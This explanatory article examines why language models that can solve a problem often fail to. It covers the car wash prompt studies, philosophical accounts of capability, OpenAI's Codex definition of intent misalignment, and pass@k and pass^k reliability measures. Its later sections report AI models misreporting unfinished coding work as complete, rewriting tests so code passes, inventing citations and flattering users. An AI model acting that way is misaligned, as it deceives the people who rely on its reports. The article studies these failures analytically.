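# Why an AI that can solve a problem may not solve it when asked

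## What does it mean to say that an AI can solve a problem?

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text in reply. A model may be able to solve a problem and still give a wrong or poor solution when asked. Its *capability* is what people can get it to do with a suitable prompt, sampling method or further training, whether or not it does so by default. Its *reliability* is how consistently it succeeds when the same task is repeated, reworded or disturbed in ordinary ways. *Elicitation* is any method of getting a model to show a capability that it does not show by default. The difference between capability and reliability matters in practice to AI companies, which are partly relying on capable AI systems to help make AI safe.

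A question about a car wash shows the difference between being able to solve a problem and solving it when asked. A user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four told him to walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the same question to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the distance changed to 100 metres. The model never recommended driving in 20 tries with the question alone. Jo then added a short instruction before the question, telling the model to act as an expert adviser and to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order, a scheme that job applicants use to prepare interview answers. The instruction contained nothing about cars,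 but with it the model gave the right answer in 17 of 20 tries.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its core is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. The function takes a list of tokens and scores every token in the model's vocabulary as a candidate to come next.

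Developers set a model's parameters in stages. During pre-training, they adjust the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting each next token in an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further, which is called fine-tuning. Some of this training uses examples of good answers. Some of it is reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the model's outputs and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In one common version, the scores come from a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

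Once someone is using the model, the parameters normally stay fixed. What varies is the prompt, meaning all the text that the model receives, and the way the software picks tokens. The prompt usually holds more than the user's question, since the company that runs the service puts its own instructions in front, often out of the user's sight. The software then turns the scores into probabilities:

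p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the function again on the longer text until the answer is complete. Suppose that "walk" and "drive" are the only possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, "drive" comes up 27% of the time. At 0.7, the setting Jo used, it comes up 19% of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero, so does its probability. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same prompt. Each token also affects the ones after it, so an early "walk" makes an argument for walking more likely.

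Developers can also turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a browser or a code editor, and letting it take many steps towards a goal. A bad draw at an early step can affect everything after it.

### Four senses of "can"

Whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 "can" answer the car wash question depends on the sense of the word. It may mean that the model succeeds in at least one try, that it succeeds on average at some rate, or that it succeeds every time. It may also mean that the model would succeed after suitable prompting or training, even if it now fails. Jo's six versions of the prompt, with 20 tries each, give different verdicts:

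| Text ahead of the question | Right answers | At least once? | Average | Every time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | No | 0% | No |
| Adviser role | 0 of 20 | No | 0% | No |
| Role, and facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 | Yes | 30% | No |
| Role and reasoning scheme | 17 of 20 | Yes | 85% | No |
| Role, scheme and facts | 19 of 20 | Yes | 95% | No |
| Role, scheme, facts and further background | 20 of 20 | Yes | 100% | Yes |

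On the bare question, the model fails in the first three senses. The lower rows show that it succeeds in the fourth. The verdicts also depend on the number of tries. At the usual 95% confidence level, a model that fails all 20 tries could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%, and one that succeeds on all 20 could have a rate as low as 86%. More tries make "at least once" easier to satisfy and "every time" harder.

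Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, make a similar distinction for rewordings. They switched off random sampling and gave 13 mostly older models several paraphrases of each factual or mathematical question. They call the share of questions that a model gets right on at least one wording its "latent" capability, and the share it gets right on every wording its "reliable" capability. The ordinary benchmark score, which uses a single wording, fell between the two. Rewording made some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, so the average score hardly changed.

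Another way to draw the line is by the probability of success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as out of a model's reach if this probability is practically zero, and as a stable capability only if it reaches some higher threshold. Between the two, a right answer may be a lucky guess. The mathematics does not determine where the upper threshold should be. A success rate of 85% might be enough for a brainstorming aid but would be far too low for a program that issues prescriptions.

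### Harding and Sharadin's account

Philosophers have argued for more than a century about what it means for a person to be able to do something. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply that literature to language models. They start from the view they think most practitioners hold, that a model can do something if it does it reliably under at least some background conditions, such as a particular prompt and sampling method. This view usefully separates competence from performance. Someone who can tell Ming vases from forgeries keeps that ability in a badly lit room, and a model may likewise have an ability that one prompt fails to bring out.

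The view counts too many things as solving a problem. Kevin might sort every vase correctly because he has memorised the labels, or because he is sorting by wear and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the user asks will give the correct sum of 23 and 34, but nobody would say it had added them.

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. On their account, a model M can do φ if and only if, under some set of background conditions, M reliably succeeds at φ across the range of questions that test φ whenever the best explanation of its output is that it was aimed at doing φ. Their shorthand is that the model succeeds when it "tries", which does not imply that it has a will or wants anything. They propose a behavioural test for trying. An output counts as an attempt at φ if it changes when the input is altered in a way that matters to φ, and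 stays the same when the input is altered in a way that does not. For addition, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing "plus" with "the sum of" should not. An output of 57 from a model instructed to output 57 fails the first half of this test, because changing the numbers to be added would not change it.

For the car wash question, the relevant change is to the purpose of the trip. If the user only wants to buy a gift voucher there, the car can stay at home and the answer should become "walk". Jo did not make this kind of comparison, but *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did so for ten models, using pairs of questions with and without a hidden requirement. The models often applied requirements that were not there. Ordinary accuracy overstated the ability of all ten, and prompting methods that had looked effective lost most of their advantage. Jo's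 17 right answers could therefore, in principle, come from a general push towards driving. However, in all 17, the model had written a statement of the task with the car as its main subject, whereas in the 3 failures the statement was about the person. This is decent evidence that the requirement affected the answers, though it comes from one question and one model.

On Harding and Sharadin's account, an evaluator could explain away almost any failure by saying that the model was not trying to do the task. For example, about 70% of the wrong answers in Jo's study treated the question as one about distance. An evaluator could call those answers attempts at a different task, discard them, and conclude that the model succeeds whenever it tries. To guard against this, Harding and Sharadin have evaluators fix the test for attempts in advance, and they advise caution about any ability that a model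 "tries" to exercise on only a narrow range of questions. They also accept that behaviour alone may not be enough to determine what a model is doing, and that researchers may have to examine its internal workings.

Reinforcement learning from human preferences makes models much less likely to produce hate speech, yet a clever prompt or a little further training can bring it back. Harding and Sharadin conclude that such training mostly changes how often a model tries and leaves the ability in place. Their view has more difficulty with a hypothetical case in which training is so thorough that no prompt could ever make the model try. Most people would then say that the model had lost the ability, even if it would still succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest that one could also require the attempt to be practically available to the model, which for a text model means having a fair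 probability of making the attempt.

### Success with only an odd prompt

Under Harding and Sharadin's account, a model that solves a kind of problem only when the prompt has one peculiar form still has the capability, provided that it is really attempting the task and succeeds across many such problems. One set of suitable conditions is enough. A prompt that contains the answer does not count as a suitable condition. Jo's reasoning scheme is a better candidate, since it contained no information about where the car was. A version of the prompt that supplied that information without the scheme produced only 6 right answers in 20.

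Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, shows that such success can depend on the rest of the prompt. With the scheme alone, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100. Jo then put the same scheme inside the prompt of a working interview-coaching product, a prompt of more than 60 lines. The model was right in 0 of 20 tries with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. One reply recommended walking, then went through the four steps and correctly noted that the car had to be there. Jo attributes the failures to instructions in the long prompt that call for the conclusion first. This explanation fits the way models generate text, but the experiment did not remove those instructions one at a time.

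*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) sets a stricter standard than Harding and Sharadin do. It counts a capability as present only if the model performs well on average across many similar questions and prompts, and still does so when they change slightly. It calls a capability "latent" if suitable prompting or a direct adjustment of the model's internal activity can bring the behaviour out, and "absent" if only training can supply it. By that standard, Sonnet 4.6's skill with the car wash question looks latent. The two accounts agree about what the model does but disagree about when to say it has the capability. The looser standard is more useful for finding out what a determined expert might get a model to do, and the stricter one for deciding whether to rely on it.

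Harding and Sharadin address the second interest with "deployment-specific" abilities, which are defined by holding the conditions of actual use fixed. In a typical web service, the user can change only the prompt, and the company controls the rest. In the coaching product, the model lacked a dependable ability to answer the car wash question, even if it had one in other settings.

They also distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it, and leave a full account of the latter to other work. A model that could not create malicious software alone might still help an inexperienced programmer create it. A model may also have an ability that its user cannot draw out. When Sonnet 4.5 got the bare question wrong, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, and the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. But only somebody who had already spotted the catch would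 think to ask that, so a user who missed it may never get the right answer.

### What a single failure or success shows

*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich) reports a test by Opper, a company that sells access to models. Opper asked each model to choose between walking and driving to a car wash, first once and then ten more times. GLM-4.7 was wrong the first time and right in 6 of the next 10 runs, so the first answer alone would have wrongly suggested that it couldn't solve the problem.

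A failed prompt does not show that a capability is absent, because the failure may be due to bad luck in sampling. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) gives two other possible causes, ambiguous wording and errors in reading the model's answer. Jo's first scoring program misread answers in this way. It looked for the words "walk" and "drive", marked every reply that discussed both as ambiguous, and gave all the prompts a score of zero.

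The wrong prompt may also leave a model's knowledge unused. According to *BrainBench* (2026), a model makes mistakes like the car wash answer because walking is sensible for most short trips, and this familiar pattern overrides a fact that the model has elsewhere. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 1,145 requests with an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model avoided the trap in only 54.8% of them, partly because the researchers had selected requests that exposed failures. When they removed the misleading framing, the models often showed the relevant common sense. They checked this only in cases where a model had noticed the problem and gone along with the request anyway, so the result is weaker evidence about cases where the model never mentioned the problem.

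A single success can be just as misleading. In Opper's test, Perplexity's Sonar model chose driving on the first run and walking on the next ten. Each time it argued from the energy needed to produce a walker's food, never from the need to have the car there. Random guessing between two options would be right half the time, but it would produce ten right answers in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. Five of the 53 models got all ten right. Faghih and colleagues point out that luck is a much weaker explanation when the answer is open-ended, because someone guessing the capital of France has thousands of cities to choose from. Even then, a model may reproduce a memorised answer from its training text and fail on a new problem of the same kind.

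It is harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. Under Harding and Sharadin's account, a model lacks an ability only if no set of background conditions would bring it out, and no evaluator can try every prompt. A long and varied search that finds nothing is good evidence that the ability is absent, but the next prompt could still reveal it. Harding and Sharadin suggest a small amount of fine-tuning as a practical alternative. Strictly, they say, fine-tuning produces a new model, but if very little of it is enough to make the model succeed, the original probably had the ability already. The amount of computing needed roughly measures how hard the ability was to bring out.

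## When a capable AI fails to help, is the fault one of ability or of alignment?

In *What is the alignment problem?*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, says that a system has a capability problem if it could not do the intended task, and an alignment problem if it does not do the task as well as it could. On his account, a system that fails at a task has one or both of these problems. Misalignment in this sense need not involve hostility. One of his examples is a computer that restarts without saving a file its owner wanted to keep.

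Leike warns that inability and misalignment are hard to tell apart in practice. To show that a system is misaligned, somebody has to prove that it could have done the task, which is difficult when it hasn't done it. Similarly, when a customer service representative doesn't answer a question, the caller usually can't tell whether the representative doesn't know the answer or was told by their employer not to give it. A new prompt can also reveal an ability that earlier ones missed, so a failure first put down to inability may later count as misalignment.

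### OpenAI's definition

OpenAI's researchers gave a more exact definition in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), their paper on Codex, a language model that they had trained further on public code from the website GitHub. They call a model *intent misaligned* if it outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A, and two conditions hold:

- The model is capable of outputting A.
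- The model is capable of telling a situation in which the user wants A from one in which the user wants B.

Under this definition, a model's capabilities include latent abilities that people can bring out by improving the prompt, fine-tuning the model on far less data than pre-training used, or changing its internals. A model also counts as capable of X if it can do another task, Y, that requires doing X.

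The condition about telling situations apart separates misalignment from misunderstanding. Suppose a user asks for a short summary, hoping for two sentences, and gets a full page. If the model had no way to tell what the user meant by "short", it is not misaligned under this definition, even though it could have written two sentences. Leike's simpler formula has no such condition. The researchers offer their conditions only as sufficient, so a model could be misaligned without meeting them. They also acknowledge in a footnote that the definition has problems.

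### The experiment with buggy code

OpenAI had trained Codex to predict the next token in existing code, so the researchers expected it to continue confused code with more confused code, even if it could write better code. To test this, they used HumanEval, a set of programming problems that each come with a description and tests to check the answer. They wrote solutions with subtle bugs for 30 of the problems. One was supposed to list the planets between two given planets, but it returned an empty list if the user named the outer planet first.

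The researchers then had Codex solve 158 problems. Sometimes the prompt began with three other problems and their correct solutions, sometimes with three buggy solutions, and sometimes with no examples. Some prompts also included an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones. The gap was larger in larger models, and the instruction narrowed it only slightly.

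The researchers concluded that Codex was misaligned. Its better results after correct examples showed that it could write better code. They did not test whether it could tell what the user wanted, but assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach it to recognise an instruction to write correct code. They also considered whether the buggy examples had left Codex unable to do better, as unfamiliar input can, but thought this unlikely to matter much because code on GitHub is full of similar bugs.

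### What later work found

The Codex result is now mainly of historical interest, but later models have shown the same weakness. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports a much larger effect in four small code models. When the half-written program they had to complete contained a potential bug, the share of problems they solved on the first try fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3%. This task is harder than OpenAI's because the model has to work around an existing bug. Some of the models may have detected the bug but lacked the skill to get around it, which would be a failure of ability. Models can also reproduce bugs from their training data when the prompt contains none. In one example from *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), GPT-3.5 completed a piece of code with the same bug that the code's programmers had originally made.

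In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found that mistakes in the prompt still make much stronger models less accurate. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on geometry problems, and accuracy fell by an average of 39% when the user suggested a wrong answer. Separately, they trained three small models on questions with deliberate errors in the prompt. These models then did 43–60% better on such prompts than models given the same training without the errors. Under OpenAI's definition, this suggests that the small models already had the ability before this training, although training on thousands of questions may also have taught them something new.

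OpenAI's researchers had also predicted that the problem would probably persist as models grew, and might get worse. The prediction that it might get worse has not held up well. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The prompt included one or two wrong solutions and told the models to check them. Accuracy typically fell by 10–20%, and in the open models it still fell substantially when the prompt said that the solution was wrong. But the strongest models lost much less accuracy. With one wrong solution to a competition mathematics problem in the prompt, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B lost 27 to 38 percentage points, depending on the competition, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost about 6 at most.

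*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a similar pattern in long tasks. Without extended reasoning, even large models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, but Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not. Skill at checking one's work therefore seems to give some protection, and part of what OpenAI called misalignment in Codex may have been a lack of that skill.

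### Listing abilities before judging alignment

Anyone who applies the definition to everyday answers has to decide what the model is capable of. Under one proposal, researchers who know a model well would list beforehand what it can and cannot do, and human labellers would use the list to mark each answer as clearly misaligned, clearly aligned or uncertain. In a draft list for the largest language models of its day, the abilities listed included spelling correctly, keeping to a requested length and saying "I don't know". Mental arithmetic with more than a few digits and knowledge of obscure facts were listed as probably beyond them. Giving such a model's user a page in reply to a request for one sentence would therefore count against its alignment. Getting the date of an obscure battle wrong would not, though failing to admit uncertainty about it might.

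The proposal also includes a test of whether a model can tell what the user wants. Researchers would fine-tune the model on a small set of labelled examples to classify answers by whether they meet the user's wishes. They would then count how often the model writes answers that it classifies as failures. Researchers have to repeat all of this for each new model, because the list soon goes out of date.

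One objection to OpenAI's indirect argument from Y to X is that a model may have to work out X internally to do Y and still be unable to state X. Similarly, a cyclist uses knowledge about balance that they could not put into words. A model that can use knowledge in planning but cannot output it is not misaligned merely because it fails to tell the user. The indirect argument still matters for safety, since a model might act on knowledge that it cannot report. But observers can rarely be sure that Y requires X, because the model may have found another way to do Y.

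In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found a related gap in three small open models. They asked the models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, yet the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries. The models could in some sense recognise these answers but not produce them. Under OpenAI's definition, this is a lack of ability, at least until someone finds a way to get the models to produce the answers.

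### A made-up citation

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot for a paper that supports a medical claim, and it cites one that doesn't exist. According to *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), models without web search did this in 10.2% to 98.4% of their responses.

The doctor wants a real reference most. If the model can't recall one, it fails for lack of ability, which a search tool might remedy. But the doctor would also rather read "I don't know of one" than get an invented reference. Any chatbot can write that sentence, and it can presumably tell a doctor from a novelist who wants a fictitious paper for a plot. Yet only two of the 26 models ever declined to answer. Claude Opus 4.8, which answered only about half the time, had the lowest rate of invention.

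It is less clear whether a model can tell that a particular reference is invented. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, 2023) found that models asked repeatedly who wrote a work often gave inconsistent answers if they had invented the work, and often answered accurately if it was real. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that real citations were also more stable across repeated runs than invented ones. A model therefore contains information that helps to separate real references from invented ones, but it took repeated questions to extract that information, and the model may not be able to use it while writing a single answer. To the extent that the model can use this information, its failure to admit ignorance looks like misalignment.

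### An unfinished task reported as finished

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, describes many failures of this kind in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. His evidence comes from his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on large jobs that are hard to check. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran so that it could be interrupted partway through a job. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It added none of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. In its report, the model presented the old versions as a way to keep the program compatible with other code. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it had not.

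He found this typical. If he asked "did you complete the full instructions?", the model would immediately say no.

The false report fits OpenAI's definition well. The user would prefer an accurate report, and the model can write one, since it does so as soon as somebody asks. It can surely also tell that the user doesn't want to be told that unfinished work is finished.

The unfinished work is a less certain case. The admission doesn't show that the model could have done the parts it skipped, which Greenblatt says were usually the harder ones. He got the model to do more of the work with insistent prompts, checklists and a second AI as a reviewer, so it could probably have done some of what it skipped. Opus 4.6 left far fewer tasks badly incomplete, but he thinks this was mostly because it can take in more text at once. If so, Opus 4.5 left work unfinished partly because its ability was limited.

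The admission also doesn't show that the model knew about the omission when it wrote the report. The question prompts it to compare its work with the instructions, and it may not have done so before. Greenblatt says only that the model might have known "at some level". The question could also lead a model to admit to an omission it hadn't made. He notes that models sometimes take a request to look for problems as a hint that there are some, and one repeatedly asked him what he was hinting at when nothing was wrong. A fair test would ask the same question after jobs the model had completed. If it admitted to omissions there too, its admissions would mean little.

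A model's account of its own motives is weaker evidence. When questioned, Opus 4.5 would agree that it had been looking for an excuse to stop. Greenblatt doubts this agreement is worth much more than another AI's opinion of the same transcript. He suspects training rewarded work for looking complete.

### A weak essay on an unsolved question

A user might ask for an essay on an unsolved question, such as how people could supervise an AI much more capable than they are, and get a fluent restatement of familiar points. The model can presumably recognize that the user wanted something better, but it is very hard to establish whether it could have written it. There are no tests to run, and experts may disagree about which of two essays is better. Another prompt may produce a different essay, but it may be impossible to show that it is an improvement.

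Greenblatt has the impression that models barely try at hard-to-check tasks. Asking a model about a flaw in its work can sometimes help show whether it was able to avoid it. Greenblatt once had AIs build a set of test questions, and the first version gave away part of the working that the questions were meant to require. The AI presented some of the data as if nothing were wrong when he asked to see it, but named the flaw at once when he asked whether there were any issues. If a model can find a contradiction in its own essay just as easily, it could probably have avoided it. But a model was probably unable to think of an idea missing from its essay if nobody else has had that idea yet. Greenblatt says that poor work on hard-to-check tasks could turn out to be mostly a capability problem or mostly an alignment problem.

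### How much apparent incompetence is misalignment?

*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, argues that people too readily blame AI failures on inability. Models can say they don't know something and can disagree with a user, but training has rewarded them for guessing and for flattery. A coding agent that rewrites the tests so that its program passes could have left them alone. Mistaking such failures for inability can make a system seem safer than it is. A military drone that cannot aim may kill a child by accident, but one that has learned to shoot anyone in a hat, because the soldiers in its training data wore hats, becomes more dangerous as its aim improves.

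Not all of the essay's examples meet OpenAI's definition. In one, a coding agent puts written instructions in an app for children learning to read, perhaps because it doesn't understand why that is a mistake. If it cannot tell what the user wants, it lacks an ability. A reader commenting on the essay objects that "misalignment" now covers the ordinary difficulty of making software work, when the idea was worth studying because it described machines that behave as if they were hostile. OpenAI's definition excludes ordinary faulty software, which cannot tell what its user wants, but it includes many failures that don't look hostile, such as Codex's buggy code.

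The opposite view is that many of these failures are limits of skill, which further progress will remove. The best reasoning models' resistance to errors in the prompt supports this view, as does the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Even Greenblatt, who leans towards misalignment as the explanation, thinks it about 70% likely that the behaviour he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, and about 45% likely that it will be almost gone. But he expects similar behaviour to persist on tasks that are very hard to check.

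Improvement from one model to the next is weak evidence about whether the older model's failure was one of ability or of alignment, because developers work on both between models. Testing whether the older model succeeds with a better prompt or a little fine-tuning is more informative. Many failures will be partly inability and partly misalignment, as when a model does better with a good prompt but still falls well short of its successor.

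## How often does a model that can solve a problem solve it?

A model that has solved a problem once may fail the next time it tries. Researchers gauge a model's capability by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and its reliability by pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

### One success or an unbroken run

Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and that the result of one attempt has no effect on the others. It fails a single attempt with probability 1 − p, and it fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

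pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that every attempt succeeds is:

pass^k = p^k

If p is 0.7 and k is 5, pass@5 is 1 − 0.3^5, or 99.8%, and pass^5 is 0.7^5, or 16.8%. The model would look almost perfect if an evaluator published only pass@5, and nearly useless if they published only pass^5.

Repeated runs of one task are usually close to independent, because the software samples new tokens each time and the model normally keeps no memory of earlier runs. However, success rates differ from task to task. A model might always solve 70% of the tasks in a benchmark and never solve the other 30%. Its average score, pass@k and pass^k would then all be 70% for any k, because extra attempts would not change the result on any task.

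| Attempts at each task | 70% chance on every task: at least one success | 70% chance on every task: all succeed | Always solves the same 70% of tasks: either measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 49% | 70% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 16.8% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 2.8% | 70% |

A model that always solves the same tasks is easier to work with, because its users can find out which tasks it fails and do those some other way. If a model has a 70% chance of solving each task, its users never know whether the next attempt will fail.

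For a whole benchmark, pass^k is the average of p^k over the tasks. At a given average success rate, it is lowest when every task has the same rate and highest when the model solves each task either always or never. The reverse is true of pass@k. Real models fall between these extremes. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) reports results on MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks that agents carry out on an Apple computer in programs such as Notes and Calendar. The best combination of model and software solved 85.2% of the tasks at least once in four tries, and 58.6% in all four. This was presumably Claude Opus 4.6 running in an agent program called OpenClaw, a combination that solved 73.7% on the first try. If it had had that same chance on every task, it would have solved about 99.5% at least once and only 30% every time. Instead, it never solved 14.8%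 of the tasks, and it solved another 26.6% in some tries but not all, which means it could do them but not dependably.

Evaluators have to estimate these measures from a limited number of runs, and putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a biased estimate. Suppose a model succeeds in 7 of 10 runs. The formula estimates pass^5 as 0.7^5, or 16.8%, which is too high on average. Counting the possible sets of five runs gives an estimate that is right on average. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, 21 contain only successes, so this estimate is 8.3%.

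Pass@k matters most when someone can easily recognise a right answer, because they can run the model several times and keep the best result. A programmer with good tests can do this. Pass^k matters when every attempt counts, as it does for an agent that pays a household's bills. Even an agent that succeeds 99% of the time at a daily task has a 74% chance of getting through 30 days without a failure.

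### Repeating the same task

Engineers who certify aircraft, nuclear plants and railway signals look at much more than an average success rate. At Princeton University, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on the standards of these industries to divide reliability into four properties:

- Consistency: the agent behaves in the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
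- Robustness: it keeps working when the wording, the data format or the tools change slightly or go wrong.
- Predictability: its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- Safety: its failures do limited harm.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model ran as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and running code, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

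Each agent did each task five times. The researchers then scored how consistent the outcomes were:

C = (1/T) Σ_t (2p_t − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks, and p_t is the share of runs of task t that succeeded. The formula comes from the variance of a result that can only be success or failure, which is p(1 − p). Its maximum is one quarter, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the results agree, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

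A model that fails every run of every task therefore gets a perfect score of 1, just like a model that always succeeds. The score measures only whether results repeat, so it means little without the accuracy. Using only five runs also makes models look somewhat more consistent than they are. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task should score 0 but would average 0.2, because five results can never split evenly and sometimes all agree by luck.

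Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents able to solve a task often failed to solve it again, and the latest models were not reliably better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways of approaching a task, so their runs vary more. Small models may also score higher because they fail more of the tasks every time, which the formula counts as consistent. The researchers offer a similar explanation for the models that became more consistent on GAIA's harder questions.

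The results varied even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, which should remove the randomness in picking tokens. But computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the text then develops differently. On GAIA, the web pages that an agent reads may also change between runs. People often use models at higher temperatures, so models may be less consistent in ordinary use than in this test.

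The researchers also compared the steps the agents took and found that an agent tended to use the same types of action in each run but in a different order. This matters to anyone auditing its work, because a procedure that is safe in one order may be unsafe in another. The amount of computing agents used also varied widely between runs, particularly on GAIA. Variation can also be useful. Someone using a model to think of ideas would not want the same list every time, and an agent that can try several approaches may cope better when one fails.

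### Changing the wording or the tools

To test robustness, Rabanser and colleagues disturbed the tasks in three ways. They simulated faults, such as timeouts and server errors, in a fifth of the agents' tool calls. They changed the format of data, so that a departure time of "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM" and the field "flight_number" became "flightNumber". They also had GPT-4o rewrite each request five times the way people really type, with abbreviations, typos and unfinished sentences, while keeping all the information. The score for each disturbance is the agent's accuracy with it divided by its accuracy without it, capped at 1.

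Most models coped well with the faults and the format changes, but the fault test was milder than it sounds. In the researchers' outline of the code, the software retries each faulty call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10%, of the faults would then reach the agent, affecting roughly 2% of all calls. The researchers say their format changes cover only a small part of what agents meet in practice.

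Rewording caused more trouble, and its effect varied greatly between models. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy, but on GAIA several lost a lot. The researchers point out that an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage. An agent searching the web may start with a mistake and base every later step on it.

This way of scoring can also miss much of the effect of wording, because a model gets a perfect robustness score if it gains as many right answers as it loses when questions are reworded. Faghih and colleagues avoided this in their paraphrase test by following each question separately. The table shows some of their results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

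| Model | Right on at least one wording | Right on the original wording | Right on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51.0% | 28.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.0% | 52.3% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 72.2% | 56.6% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.7% | 76.3% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 75.5% | 65.2% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3 32B with extended reasoning | 87.6% | 81.8% | 69.8% |

The first and last columns resemble pass@k and pass^k, with different wordings in place of repeated runs. For GPT-4.1, they differ by 27 percentage points. Of the questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in their original wording, it answered 44.8% correctly in at least one other wording. On SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, it answered 49.2% correctly in at least one wording but only 25.0%, about half as many, in every wording.

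Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA with the original wording of the questions. It got the same score when the researchers took its most common result across the wordings of each question, but it lost about a third of its original right answers and gained the same number on other questions.

The share of questions that a model gets right on every wording depends partly on how many wordings the researchers try and how good those wordings are. One paraphrase that accidentally changes a question's meaning can make a reliable model look unreliable. An AI model wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed any that seemed to differ in meaning from the original. When people judged about 1,250 pairs of questions, they agreed with the automatic checks in 92% to 98% of cases, with the highest agreement on TruthfulQA. Even if only 2% of paraphrases were faulty, a question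 with eight paraphrases would have about a 15% chance of including a faulty one. Faulty paraphrases may therefore explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because a large gap remained on a set of school mathematics problems when the researchers required two AI judges to approve each paraphrase.

### Whether a model's confidence is any guide

Unreliable help is less of a problem if the model gives a warning when it is likely to be wrong. After every task, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. They then measured two properties that people easily confuse.

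Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual success rate. If a model is well calibrated, it succeeds in about 80% of the cases where it gives 80% confidence. To measure this, the researchers sorted the tasks into groups by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of successes:

calibration = 1 − Σ_b (n_b / N) × |y_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in group b, N is the total number of tasks, y_b is the success rate in the group, and c_b is the average confidence.

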